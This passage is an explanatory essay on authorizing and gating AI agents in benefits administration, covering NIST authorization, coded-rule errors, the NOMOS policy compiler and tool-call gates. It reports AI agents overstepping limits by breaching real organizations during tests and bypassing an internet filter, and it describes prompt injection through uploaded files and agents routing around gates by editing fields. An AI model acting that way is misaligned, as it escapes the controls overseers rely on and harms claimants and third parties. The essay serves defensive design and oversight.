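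The sanction also applies to the system rather than to its decisions. Nothing in NIST's framework cancels notices that an unauthorized system has already sent, whereas a tax penalty issued without a supervisor's approval is invalid.

### An authorized system can still decide unlawfully

An authorization to operate doesn't establish whether Rosa owes $600, and even a program that applies the wage rule perfectly can't stop an intruder from editing the wage records it reads.

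A benefits agency therefore needs a condition on the system s and another on each case c:

∀c: □(cut(c) → (valid(s) ∧ ready(c)))

In this formula, ready(c) means that the agency has verified the facts in that case, given notice and dealt with any objection.

M-25-21, the White House memorandum on federal AI, adds a third approval, for AI risk. This approval covers only the functions that rely on AI, while a security authorization covers everything inside the system's boundary.

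It makes sense to keep the security and AI reviews separate because they require different skills. Someone who can judge whether a database is well protected may know nothing about benefit rules. But some questions could belong to either review, such as whether an employer's website is accurate when Rosa's agent reads wages from it, and each official may assume the other has checked. An agency should assign such questions to a named official before anyone signs.

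### Banks check whether the model is right

Bank supervisors have asked for a check that security authorization leaves out, which is whether a model gives good answers. The best-known US text is the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued in 2011. It told banks to have models validated by people who had not built them and did not use them. Validators were to examine the reasoning and data behind a model, compare it with alternatives, and compare its predictions with what later happened. If they found serious faults, the bank was to forbid the model's use or restrict it tightly until someone fixed them. Material changes to a model called for validation too. (This was guidance and not a regulation, so supervisors can revise or withdraw it without new legislation.)

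To test Rosa's agent, a validator could prepare a few hundred payslips with known answers. One might show $3,000 paid in October for work done in August, and the validator would check which month the agent assigned it to. None of the security controls would reveal if the agent chose the wrong month.

Comparing predictions with results is harder for benefits than for loans. A bank eventually finds out whether a borrower repaid, but a benefits agency may never find out that it wrongly cut someone off, because many people don't appeal. To find these errors, the agency would have to check a random sample of finished cases by hand.

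### What counts as a change to an agent

A significant change to a system can trigger a new authorization decision. NIST defines a significant change as one "likely to substantively affect the security or privacy posture of a system". Its examples include a new operating system, a new or upgraded application, and changes to how the system processes information. Each agency sets its own criteria.

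This works fairly well for ordinary software, where a programmer can usually say what a new version does differently. An agent's behaviour also depends on its model, its written instructions (the prompt), its tools and whatever it reads. A small edit to any of these can have large effects that nobody predicted.

| Change to the agent | What might go wrong | Does it resemble one of NIST's examples? |
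|---|---|---|
| The vendor supplies a newer model | It reads unclear payslips differently | Yes, an upgraded application |
| A manager edits one line of the prompt | It estimates wages where it used to ask | Perhaps, a change in processing |
| It gets a tool for sending letters | A wrong notice goes out before a caseworker sees it | Yes, a new application or service |
| It starts reading files that claimants upload | A file contains hidden instructions, which the agent follows | Yes, if the files hold a new type of information |

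An agency would most easily overlook the prompt edit, which takes a minute and needs no installation but could do more harm than a new operating system.

Agencies also have an incentive to call changes minor. OWASP's *NIST SP 800 37r1 FPD Appendix F* (2009), a page of reviewers' comments on an earlier draft of the framework, describes agencies that treated no change as significant, largely to avoid reauthorization, and warns that agencies may delay valuable upgrades for the same reason. One reviewer, Dan Philpott, objected that the draft definition of a significant change covered almost anything done on a computer, and wanted a threshold closer to the one NIST now uses. These are practitioners' impressions from 17 years ago, not survey results, but the incentive remains. An agency that had to reauthorize its agent after every prompt edit would probably stop improving the prompt.

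One remedy is to decide beforehand which changes need approval. Under a rule from FedRAMP, the government's programme for authorizing cloud services, a provider lists the types of change that would affect risk, and the authorizing official approves the list, according to ATO Pathways. Rosa's agency could agree that a new model or tool always needs approval, while a prompt edit needs it only if it changes the agent's answers to the test payslips.

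Software can enforce part of this. The agency can compute a hash h from the model version, the prompt and the list of tools:

∀s, h: ¬run(s, h) W authorize(s, h)

This is the same fix that tied Ben's approval to one amount. If someone edits the prompt, the hash no longer matches and the agent won't start. The gate can't distinguish a corrected spelling mistake from a dangerous new instruction, so someone still has to sort the changes. It also can't detect a change that doesn't affect the hash, such as a vendor altering a model without renaming it or a claimant uploading a malicious file.

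Vendors are a particular problem because many agencies will rent a model instead of running their own. Under NIST's framework, an agency can rely on another federal body's authorization of a shared service and issue a shorter "authorization to use". It must then ensure that the vendor reports significant changes. But the vendor may consider a new model a routine improvement and not report it, so the agency may not learn of the change until its notices start to look different.

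An agency can authorize a standard system once and install it at many sites if the copies are identical in the ways that matter, including their software and the information they handle. This works for office workstations. But copies of an agent are no longer identical if each local office writes its own prompt, even though they run the same model.

### NIST's unfinished controls for agents

NIST has been working on agent security since 2025, but it has not yet finished a set of controls that an authorizing official could apply. In August 2025 it proposed "overlays", versions of its control catalogue adapted to particular kinds of system (*Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*). One of the five proposed uses covers single agents, and another covers groups of agents.

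By October 2026, NIST had posted an outline for predictive AI, such as scoring models, but only descriptions for agents. That month it retitled the project page *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, because an executive order had directed agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

NIST sought advice in January through its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reported wide agreement that agents bring new threats and that existing security practices still apply but need adapting. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), respondents repeatedly asked for an overlay for agents and for a layer of ordinary, predictable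 software that enforces policy. Respondents from Princeton argued that critical infrastructure needs reliability of 99.9% to 99.999%. Even at 99.9%, an agent that handled 400 files a day would get about two wrong every working week.

Anthropic and Microsoft told NIST that existing definitions of a security incident don't fit an agent that has permission to be in a system and causes harm there. In October, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, published new definitions in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). One of them is a "control incident," in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits its operator set, such as making an unauthorized payment.

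The definition excludes actions that an attacker caused. If hidden text in a claimant's payslip instructed the agent to change her bank account, and the agent did so, the three agencies would treat the change as an instructed action. An official deciding whether to renew an authorization therefore needs to see both the incidents that meet the definition and those that attackers caused, since money can go missing in either case.

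Later in October, NIST staff and a co-author published ten principles for agent identity. The principles include giving each agent its own identity, keeping its access minimal and revocable, and separating what it may do from what it decides to try. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that NIST acknowledges current technology and standards don't fully meet every principle.

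None of this changes what A-130 requires, and the October practices are voluntary. M-25-21 gave agencies until the end of 2025 to update their policies where necessary, including those on authorization and continuous monitoring of AI, but let them decide the content. Two agencies authorizing the same AI agent could reasonably choose different controls.

### Tests that reached the real internet

AI companies have their own version of this problem when they test or train a model, because an agent can do damage before any customer uses it. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organizations during cybersecurity tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The testers had assumed that the models were working in a closed environment, and had told them they were offline. In fact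 a misunderstanding with the company's evaluation partner had left a live internet connection, according to Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*

The missing precondition was a check that the environment e was isolated:

∀e: ¬start(e) W isolated(e)

An engineer could test the environment's isolation in minutes by trying to reach several outside addresses from inside it. Telling the model it was offline did not disconnect it, and may have increased the risk, since a model that believes it is offline has less reason to treat a target as real.

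The October practices advise developers to restrict network access to an approved list where possible, test the controls before relying on them, and expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the practices also include a risk assessment before a training run, evaluation or deployment, which should start only when the organization's leaders are satisfied with the risk. After an incident, developers should confirm that the strengthened controls would have caught it, for example by replaying what the agent did, which is a much better test than checking whether the controls are switched on.

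OpenAI had a related failure in September. It relied on a filter to block lookups of internet addresses, but an agent in a training run got past it and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run and paused other training of its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

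Confidence is a weak condition because the company decides when it is confident. OpenAI also argued that month for requiring safety cases before frontier training runs continue. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated purpose. It would at least make claims that others could check, such as "the agent can't reach the internet". It is similar to the documentation supporting an authorization to operate, but a federal system also needs a designated official to accept the risk. A safety case written and approved by the training team alone would lack most of the protection.

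### Slow paperwork or continuous checking

Critics usually complain that authorization produces documents instead of security. The government partly agrees. Its account of the 2016 revision of *A-130* describes a move away from treating security as a set of "compliance exercises". NIST calls the process "potentially costly and time-consuming" when explaining why one agency should reuse another's work. A two-year-old authorization file is of little use if the system changes every month.

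The alternative is ongoing authorization, which can replace the fixed end date. After a full initial review, the agency monitors its controls continuously, and the official decides at set intervals and after certain events whether the risk is still acceptable. An older version of NIST's rule, in Tenable's *Security Authorization*, already let continuous monitoring satisfy the earlier requirement to reauthorize every three years. The General Services Administration, which manages buildings and purchasing for the government, uses biannual reviews, according to its *Ongoing Authorization (OA) Program*.

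For agents this is more practical than a new file after every edit. But a change can take effect before the official sees it, and for that change monitoring has replaced the precondition. Suppose a prompt edit makes Rosa's agent misread payslips, and it handles 400 files each working day. The agency would have to recheck up to 2,000 files if monitoring caught the fault within a week, and about 50,000 if nobody noticed until a review six months later.

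Which of these happens depends on what the agency monitors. NIST warns that ongoing authorization isn't practical unless software does a substantial part of the monitoring, and that automated tools don't cover every control. A typical tool can report a missing security update but won't detect that the agent has started counting August's wages in October. To catch that error, the agency would need to run its test payslips through the live agent every day and stop the agent if the answers changed.

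Some changes should still require the official's signature in advance. If the agency wants the agent to send notices by itself, the official should decide whether to allow this before the first letter goes out, because a letter can't be taken back once Rosa has read it, even if monitoring later finds a mistake.

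## Turning written rules into conditions a machine can check

Benefits software that passes its security review may still apply rules that differ from the law. In September 2004, Colorado launched the Colorado Benefits Management System, which determines eligibility for food stamps, welfare and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Citron found that programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into the system by April 2007.

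One of them denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that no law authorized. Another stopped food stamps for people with past drug problems, which broke Colorado law. Some mistakes favoured claimants, such as one that gave food stamps to students who didn't work the required 20 hours a week. The error rate for food stamps rose from about 2.9% before the launch to 7.4% in 2005, when the national rate was 5.5%.

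Caseworkers reviewed and finalized the system's decisions, but errors continued. When caseworkers did notice an error, they often had to enter false data to make the program produce the right answer. Officials published 5,943 pages of workarounds.

### How a policy changes on its way into code

Citron argues that programmers make policy when they translate it into code, usually without meaning to. Federal law limited unemployed, childless adults to three months of food stamps, with six exceptions that refer to further exceptions. The three-month limit is easy to code, and a programmer may be tempted to leave out the exceptions. The cost of automation can also influence which policies an agency adopts. A legal services worker she cites said that IT specialists in Massachusetts talked officials out of benefits policies that would have been expensive to automate.

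Once a wrong rule is in the code, the person it harms may be unable to find out what happened. Citron gives the example of a 60-year-old woman in Colorado who loses her apartment, stays with her sister for two weeks and then lives on the street. Federal law counts her as homeless, which can increase her food stamps, but the system classifies her as not homeless.

The caseworker may have entered a fact wrongly, or a programmer may have written a rule that excludes anyone who has stayed with relatives, although the law allows stays of up to 90 days. The system also prompted caseworkers to record whether a homeless claimant was a "beggar", which no federal or state policy required, and the answer may have counted against her. Because the system kept no record of the rules it applied, nobody could tell her which of these had happened. The law treats them differently, since a mistake of fact calls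 for a hearing, while a new rule should normally go through public comment first.

### One error in thousands of cases

Under *Mathews*, courts decide whether an extra safeguard is worth its cost. Citron thinks they will usually get this wrong if they consider one claimant at a time. A class action in California alleged that one wrongly coded rule had cancelled Medicaid for more than 5,000 people for missing an annual review that the law didn't require. Suppose an expert would charge $50,000 to find the error. A court weighing that cost against one person's benefits would probably refuse to order the work, even though it would cost only $10 per person when spread over 5,000 people.

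In *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), the Supreme Court declined to require full hearings for short school suspensions, partly because schools would have to pay for a hearing in every later case. An agency, by contrast, pays to correct a line of code only once. But the correction helps other claimants only if the agency makes it, and Colorado took two years to fix the cancer rule even though newspapers had reported it. A court that counts the savings in other cases therefore also needs to order the correction.

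Citron proposes several remedies:

- Systems should keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each small decision, so that notices can give real reasons.
- Hearing officers should learn that people trust computers too much, and should explain in detail any reliance on a program's answer.
- Vendors should publish their source code.
- Independent policy experts should write test cases with known answers, and agencies should run them before launch and whenever the policy changes.
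- The public should have a say in how agencies design and test these systems.

Testing is the most useful of these as a precondition, because an agency can refuse to accept a system until it passes. Colorado launched its system statewide after a 20-day trial in a few counties, and the contractor had not tested whether the coded rules matched the policy. Publishing the code is of limited help. A systems analyst told Citron that deciphering Colorado's code would have been slow and expensive even if the state had released it.

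### Rules, standards and unsettled words

Citron also argues that agencies should not automate decisions that depend on standards rather than rules, an old distinction in law. "Thirty days have passed" is a rule, because it fixes in advance which facts settle the question. "The notice was adequate" is a standard, because someone has to weigh the circumstances of the case. Rules are predictable and easy to apply, and they make it harder for officials to favour people they like, but standards work better in cases that nobody foresaw. Citron treats phrases such as "the decision-maker may" as a sign that a law calls for human judgement.

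The distinction is less firm than it looks, because rules contain general words too. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart pointed out in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that such words have clear cases and unsettled ones, a feature he called "open texture". A ban on vehicles in a park plainly covers an ordinary car, but whether it covers a child's electric toy car depends on the ban's purpose, and its drafters may never have considered toy cars. Similarly, "earns more than $1,500 in a month" seemed to settle Rosa's case until part of her October pay turned out to be for work she did in August.

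People often resolve such cases without noticing, but a program applies whatever its programmers wrote. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) describes how Arkansas replaced nurses' home assessments of disabled people with software that determined how much care they needed. The software reduced an amputee's home care because he had no "foot problems". Officials later admitted they did not know how the system worked.

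### A nationality law in code

In 1986 Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and colleagues published *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*. They translated a large part of the 1981 Act into Prolog, a language in which a programmer writes down rules and the computer draws conclusions from them. The Act begins with people born in the UK after it took effect. Such a person x is a citizen if, at the time of the birth, a parent y was a citizen or was settled in the country:

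citizen(x) ← born_in_uk(x) ∧ ∃y: (parent(y, x) ∧ (citizen(y) ∨ settled(y)))

Here ← means "if" and ∃y means "there is some y". Dates, family relationships, definitions and cross-references translate well, and a computer can reliably follow a chain of them through many sections.

The Act's clause on abandoned babies is harder. It treats a newborn found abandoned in the UK as born there to a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". Prolog can express this conveniently because it treats a statement as false if it can't derive it from the facts it has. If nobody has shown the contrary, the baby is a citizen. But if a clerk forgets to record that a mother was settled in the UK, the same convention will make the program conclude that she wasn't, and her child will be denied a citizenship that the law grants.

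Other parts of the Act barely translate into conditions a machine can check. An applicant for naturalization must be "of good character", which no list of facts fully defines. An official can enter the answer and a program can usefully apply the rest of the Act to it, but the official has made the difficult part of the decision.

Later projects, often called "rules as code", try to write laws in a form that computers can run. One is Catala, a programming language for legislation that Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko introduced in 2021. Programmers put each piece of code beside the paragraph of law it implements, so a lawyer can check the two together. They can also write a general rule and then its exceptions, as statutes do. This structure would have made it easier to notice that the exceptions to the three-month food stamp limit were missing. When the researchers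 coded France's family benefits in Catala, they found a bug in the official software.

They also coded a US tax rule that excludes up to $250,000 of profit on the sale of a home if the owner lived there for two of the previous five years. Applying that rule is mostly arithmetic, but people who sell sooner can get part of the exclusion if they moved because of "unforeseen circumstances". Software can calculate the partial exclusion once somebody has decided whether the circumstances count, though regulations can settle some common cases in advance.

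### NOMOS: from policy text to a gate

Programmers write the code in all of these projects. A company that uses AI agents may have pages of policy in ordinary English and no one to translate it, so it pastes the policy into the agent's instructions and relies on the agent to follow it. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, describe a compiler that turns such a policy into a gate on the agent's tool calls. It works in four passes:

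1. Ordinary software splits the policy into clauses.
2. A language model proposes rules for each clause. It does this five times, because its answers vary.
3. Ordinary software checks every proposed rule, then repairs or rejects the defective ones. Rules that appear in too few of the five samples also drop out.
4. Ordinary software writes out the surviving rules, each with the sentence it came from, and a report of every repair and rejection.

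The model may complete the phrase "block when ..." only with a condition from a fixed list. People have to write that list for each kind of business, along with the code that evaluates each condition. A clause can't become a rule if it needs a condition that isn't on the list. The gate runs without a language model and takes its facts only from tool results and the user's messages, so an agent can't open it by claiming that the customer has agreed.

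Each rule is either a precondition, which blocks a tool until something is true, or a prohibition, which blocks it while something is true. Two rules from an airline's policy show the difference.

| Fact in the gate's record | Precondition: the customer has confirmed the change | Prohibition: the ticket is basic economy |
|---|---|---|
| True | Allow | Block |
| False | Block | Allow |
| Missing | **Block** | **Allow** |

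The gate treats a missing fact as false, much as Prolog does, so when a fact is missing, a precondition blocks the action (fails closed) but a prohibition allows it (fails open). The compiler therefore turns clauses about confirmation and authorization into preconditions where it can. A designer can often rewrite a prohibition the same way. For example, "block if the fare is basic economy" can become "block until the record shows a fare other than basic economy." Both rules give the same result when the fare is known, but the second also blocks when nobody has looked up the booking.

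### Rules that block themselves

Yu and colleagues compiled the policies of an airline and a shop from τ²-bench, a public test for customer-service agents. The language model produced 79 candidate rules for the airline and 53 for the shop. The checks found structural defects in 37% of the airline rules and 13% of the shop rules. After removing defective and duplicate rules, the compiler kept 10 for the airline and 5 for the shop.

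The worst defect came from an instruction to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation, by finding their user ID from an email address or from a name and zip code. The model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication:

∀t: ¬use(t) W authenticated

But the tools t included the two that look up the user ID, and only those two can make "authenticated" true. Because the rule blocked them until the customer was authenticated, the agent could never do anything. The compiler repaired the rule by removing the two lookup tools from the blocked list.

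Other proposed rules had less dramatic defects. One required the customer's confirmation before the agent could even check a flight's status. Some depended on an input that the blocked tool doesn't have. Others required authentication at the airline, where the agent has no tool for it.

A more powerful model made some of the same mistakes. One of its rules would have refused every call to all 14 airline tools. When Yu and colleagues switched off all the checks for a separate batch of candidates, eight of the 14 resulting airline rules and three of the five shop rules could not work.

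The deadlock check examines one rule at a time, so it misses two rules that block each other. In a benefits office, one rule might forbid sending a notice until a caseworker has verified the facts, while another forbids verifying them until the claimant has received the notice and sent her payslips. Together these rules stop the case permanently, even though each is reasonable alone. A further check could look for such loops by tracing what each action has to wait for.

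### A rule that was backwards

A rule can pass every structural check and still have the wrong meaning. In a third policy, for a telephone company, an instruction told the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. For each bill b, the first formula below is what the company wanted and the second is what the compiler produced:

□(request(b) → overdue(b))

□(request(b) → ¬overdue(b))

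The compiled rule blocked payment requests in the only circumstances where the company wanted them. Yu and colleagues found the mistake by replaying the rule over recorded conversations of an agent working without a gate. In conversations where the agent had completed its task, the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. The compiler had applied the same condition to the tool that restores a suspended phone line, where it was correct and refused none of 44 calls. The repair therefore has to remove the rule from the payment request tool but keep it on the tool that restores lines.

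Replay needs no new test cases, and an agency with old case files could do something similar. But the recorded agent doesn't react to a refusal, so replay shows only what the rule would have blocked, not how a live conversation would have gone. The threshold for flagging a rule, 90% of calls refused, also came from this one example. In the airline tests, one rule refused five of the six bookings in successful conversations and was not flagged.

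### What the gate changed

Yu and colleagues measured violations against a separate set of handwritten rules. They considered only calls that change a record, such as cancelling a flight, and counted a call as a violation if it broke any of those rules.

| Setting | Violations | Violations if one "yes" can cover several changes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, no gate | 66.3% | 36.8% | 39.2% |
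| Airline, gate | 2.6% | 2.6% | 47.6% |
| Shop, no gate | 30.8% | 13.6% | 52.4% |
| Shop, gate | 6.9% | 5.3% | 50.2% |

The gate clearly reduced violations. For the airline, part of the reduction came from the agent making only a third as many changes with the gate as without it. It still completed at least as many tasks, since many of the blocked changes would have made it fail. At the shop, the agent made almost as many changes as before.

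The third column is an example of open texture. Both policies require the customer's explicit confirmation before the agent changes anything. If the agent lists two changes and the customer says yes once, it is unclear whether she has confirmed both. The hand-written rules require a new "yes" for each change. If one "yes" can cover several changes, almost half of the airline violations no longer count as violations.

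Many of the remaining violations at the shop involved policies that the compiler never turned into rules. Of the 40 changes that got past the gate and broke a hand-written rule, 21 concerned where a refund may go or whether a customer can exchange an item for the same item. When the compiler misses a clause, calls that violate it go through without a warning.

The gate also blocked legitimate actions. Under the airline's policy, "Basic economy flights cannot be modified", so the compiler blocked the tool that changes flights for basic economy tickets. That tool also handles cabin upgrades, which another clause allows on these tickets. The people who wrote the reference rules had made the same mistake, so their rules counted some permitted upgrades as violations. Comparing a compiled rule with a human-written one won't reveal an error that both contain.

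### When the agent finds the account number itself

Another public test, AgentDojo, plants an attacker's instructions in the files and messages an agent reads. Yu and colleagues used its banking tasks to compare NOMOS with Progent, another system whose gate checks each tool call. Progent can use a language model to write a new policy for each user request, while NOMOS compiles the bank's written policy once.

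| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 79.2% |
| Progent, automatic version | 5.6% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 70.8% |

Progent's remaining failures came from requests that didn't name an account, such as "pay the bill, like last month". Those words don't identify the right account, so a policy based on them let the attacker's number through. NOMOS applied a rule from the bank's policy that allows payments only to people the user has named or paid before. This also blocked one genuine bill payment, because the correct account number appeared only in the bill.

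The comparison with Progent is somewhat biased towards NOMOS. NOMOS's developers ran it, and they used only Progent's automatic version because the public code doesn't include the hand-written policies that had stopped every attack in Progent's own tests. The difference on ordinary tasks could also be due to chance, since there were only 16. AgentDojo has no written bank policy, so Yu and colleagues wrote one, then revised it after seeing how it affected ordinary tasks.

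The zero also excludes some misdirected payments. In eight of 288 attacks, the agent responded to the planted instructions by paying someone the user had dealt with before, which the policy allows. Stopping such payments would require an approval tied to each one.

The gate disrupts ordinary work much more when an agent's normal job is to act on things it reads. In tests with the workplace chat program Slack, the gate stopped every attack, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 90.5% to 14.3%. To summarize an article that a colleague posted, the agent must open a link the user never typed, and the gate can't always distinguish this from an attack.

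All of these results come from a preprint by a company, Corners, which has published the compiled rules and the hand-written checker but not the compiler or the gate. Most of the tests used a fairly small language model as the agent. A stronger model might break fewer rules without a gate, leaving less for the gate to prevent.

### Proving that code meets its contract

VeriGuard, as Yu and colleagues describe it, uses formal proof to check the code that a language model writes for a policy. A program called a verifier tries to prove that the code meets a contract, which states precisely what must be true before the code runs and what will be true afterwards. If the proof fails, the model revises the code and the verifier tries again.

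This gives a stronger guarantee than the checks in NOMOS, because the proof covers every input the contract allows, while a replay covers only past conversations. But if someone wrote the overdue-bill contract backwards, the verifier would still approve code that refused every legitimate request. VeriGuard also uses a language model at run time to match the agent's data to the inputs the policy code expects, so correct code could still receive the wrong facts.

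Yu and colleagues could not compare the two systems directly because VeriGuard's developers had released no code and used different tests. For a short list of rules about known tools, simple checks and replay are probably the better place to start. Proof is more valuable when the code is complicated, as in a benefit formula with many exceptions, and a lawyer can check that the contract states the right result.

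### "Adequate notice and a meaningful opportunity to respond"

A requirement of adequate notice and a meaningful opportunity to respond is a standard, so no gate can check it as written. A programmer can only break it into proxies, which are facts that a computer can check and that usually go with the thing that matters. As Citron explains, notice must tell people what is in dispute, what evidence the government has and how it will decide. One possible set of proxies for Rosa's $600 debt would be:

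| What the law wants | What the gate checks | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|
| The notice reaches her | The postal service recorded delivery at her current address | She is in hospital |
| She knows what is in dispute | The notice gives the month, the amount and the employer | The explanation is too confusing to follow |
| She can see the evidence | The wage record is attached | The record doesn't show when she did the work |
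| She knows how the agency decided | The notice quotes the rule in the program's audit trail | The rule itself is wrong |
| She has enough time | Thirty days have passed since delivery | Her old employer takes six weeks to find her payslips |
| Someone considers her reply | An official recorded a decision and reasons after it arrived | The official copied the program's answer |

Each proxy is useful. Colorado's system sent notices that read only "Eligibility Denied", and the second check would have blocked them. But a letter can pass all six checks and still be inadequate, particularly if the agency designs its letters to pass. The checks should therefore be a minimum. A caseworker who learns that Rosa is in hospital needs a way to keep the gate shut for a reason that isn't on the list.

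The treatment of missing facts matters here too. The rule added earlier for Rosa's objection works as a prohibition, because it blocks the cut while an objection is outstanding. If her letter is lying unopened in the post room, the log contains no objection and the gate opens. It is safer to make the absence of an objection something that a person has to confirm:

∀c: ¬cut(c) W clear(c)

clear(c) means that an official has checked the post after the response period ended and recorded that no objection is waiting for a decision. If nobody opens the post, the agency can't collect the money, so it has a reason to open the post.

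The agency should then test the whole set of checks on old cases before relying on it. Notices that a court or hearing officer found inadequate, like the questionnaires Michigan sent, should fail at least one check, and most notices that survived a challenge should pass them all. If a check blocks nearly all of the notices that survived, someone may have written its condition backwards.

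## Specifying and enforcing preconditions for AI agents

An agency that has written its condition the right way round still has to decide what the gate watches. With an AI agent, a poor choice can make a correct condition useless. Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues (2026), in *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows*, tested this with an agent that serves a bank's customers. The agent had to complete an identity check before it changed any record:

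¬change W verify

In one version, the agent had only the bank's documents to follow, and nothing enforced the rule. In another, a program sorted the conversation into phases such as greeting, verification and execution, and sent the agent back to verification if it reached execution too early. The last version had no phases, but it intercepted every call that would change a record and returned a request to verify the customer if the agent had not already done so.

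| Where the check sat | Tasks with an unauthorized change | Tasks completed | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 4.3% | 46.2% | $0.009 |
| On the agent's phase | 4.4% | 20.0% | $0.016 |
| On the tools | 0% (0 of 467 calls) | 49.0% | $0.022 |

The phase check failed because the program had to infer the phase. When it inferred wrongly, the agent could change a record in what the program had classified as the advice phase. The program also limited which tools the agent could use in each phase, which probably explains much of the fall in completed tasks.

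A tool check should produce a zero by construction, so the more useful finding is that the agent completed about as many tasks as before. The evidence for this is thin, because the rates of 4.3% and 4.4% represent about four tasks each. Lim and colleagues also tested the check on only one model, DeepSeek-v4-Pro, once per task, and gave it the relevant documents in advance.

With Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, better written instructions cut the share of tasks with an unauthorized change from 41.7% to 15.6%, but the agent also completed fewer tasks. The remaining 15.6% is a good reason not to rely on instructions alone.

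### Testing each gate separately

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, studied an airline's service agent whose tools carry out any well-formed request. If the agent asks to cancel a booking that it isn't allowed to cancel under the airline's policy, the tool cancels it and reports no error. In 78% of the agent's failures, the database ended up wrong without any tool raising an error.

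Reddy and colleagues added four gates, which check whether a booking qualifies for cancellation, whether a baggage change follows the rules, whether the agent is trying to change the number of passengers, and whether it has read a record before editing it. With the gates, the agent completed 42.0% of tasks, up from 29.6%, and a repeat with new runs gave almost the same gain. Blocking a forbidden change can help an agent finish its task, because the change would have left the database wrong and a refusal lets the agent look for a permitted alternative.

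The agent in those tests ran on gpt-4o-mini, an old and small model by 2026 standards. With the newer GPT-5.2, the gates raised completion from 61.2% to 71.6%, but nobody has repeated that run, and the true gain could be close to zero. The gates blocked at least one call in 43 of the 250 attempts, which Reddy and colleagues take as evidence that stronger models still try to make forbidden changes.

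An audit of these gates and a fifth candidate found large differences. It counted a block as right if the benchmark's reference solution also avoided the blocked call.

| Gate | Calls blocked | Blocked rightly |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 161 |
| Read before editing | 90 | 70 |
| Baggage | 42 | 2 |
| Basic economy fares | 18 | 15 |
| Number of passengers | 9 | 9 |

The baggage gate was right only 5% of the time. An airline that looked only at the overall gain would have missed this, because the cancellation gate produced nearly all of the gain. In a benefits office, a gate that inaccurate might block increases that claimants are owed, and the claimants would have no way of knowing.

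A gate that applies its policy correctly can still leave an agent stuck, though explaining its refusals may help. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate written in Lean 4, a language whose software checks mathematical proofs, and proves that the gate applies its policy exactly as written. In one task, the agent kept running into the same refusal and failed all five attempts. Across tests with five small Qwen models, agents completed 72.7% of customer-service tasks without the gate, 68.9% when refusals gave no reason, and 70.9% when refusals named the broken rule and added a hint. The difference between the two kinds of refusal could be due to chance.

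The agents made at least 33 forbidden calls in 1,390 conversations without the gate, and none with it. The gate's guarantee covers only the rules that Sankar and colleagues formalized, and it assumes that every call passes through the gate and that the gate receives accurate facts.

### Ending a benefit by editing an income field

Suppose Rosa's agency now lets its agent edit case records, send letters and end benefits. The agency blocks the `end_benefit` tool until `ready(c)` is true, which requires verification, notice to Rosa and an answer to any objection.

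The agent spreads Rosa's wages evenly over three months, the mistake her caseworker once caught, and enters $1,800 as her monthly income. That is over her programme's $1,500 limit, so her $600 benefit stops. The agent caused this by updating a field, without using end_benefit or trying to avoid the gate.

The best fix is to attach the condition to the effect of a call instead of the name of the tool:

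∀a, c: □(run(a, c) → (after(a, c) ≥ before(c) ∨ ready(c)))

- run(a, c) means that the agent's call a takes effect on case c.
- before(c) is the monthly payment the claimant is due now.
- after(a, c) is the payment she would be due once the call had run.

To find after(a, c), the gate makes the change on a copy of the record and runs the payment calculation on it. The results before Rosa has had any notice would be:

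| Call | Payment before | Payment after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the award | $600 | $0 | Blocked |
| Enter income of $1,800 | $600 | $0 | Blocked |
| Enter income of $1,200 | $600 | $600 | Allowed |
| Change her bank account | $600 | $600 | **Allowed** |

The last row exposes a gap, because Rosa could lose her money even if the amount stays the same. The agency therefore has to list every effect that matters to a claimant, including where the money goes and when it arrives. This list should still be much shorter than a list of tools and change less often.

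LEANGUARD uses a version of this idea in some of its tests. Each tool has a contract, reviewed in advance, that states what it can read or change, and a call runs only if the application has granted permission for all of those effects. Sankar and colleagues needed contracts for 199 tools in seven kinds of business, and somebody has to write each contract and update it whenever the tool changes. A contract also isn't enough for Rosa's case, because it might state that a tool edits income but not that the edit stops her payment. Only the payment calculation can show that, and it may contain errors too, as Colorado's did.

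The condition also delays correct updates. If Rosa reports a new job and the agent enters her actual wage, the gate will hold the reduction until she has received notice. In a programme like hers, the agency could overpay another $600 and probably wouldn't recover it.

### Many small reductions

Suppose an official must also sign any reduction of more than $100 a month. The agent finds separate errors in one file and, after giving notice of each, makes reductions of $60, $70 and $50. Rosa loses $180 a month and nobody has signed. A cumulative limit fixes this:

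∀c, x: □(reduce(c, x) → (total(c) + x ≤ 100 ∨ sign(c, x)))

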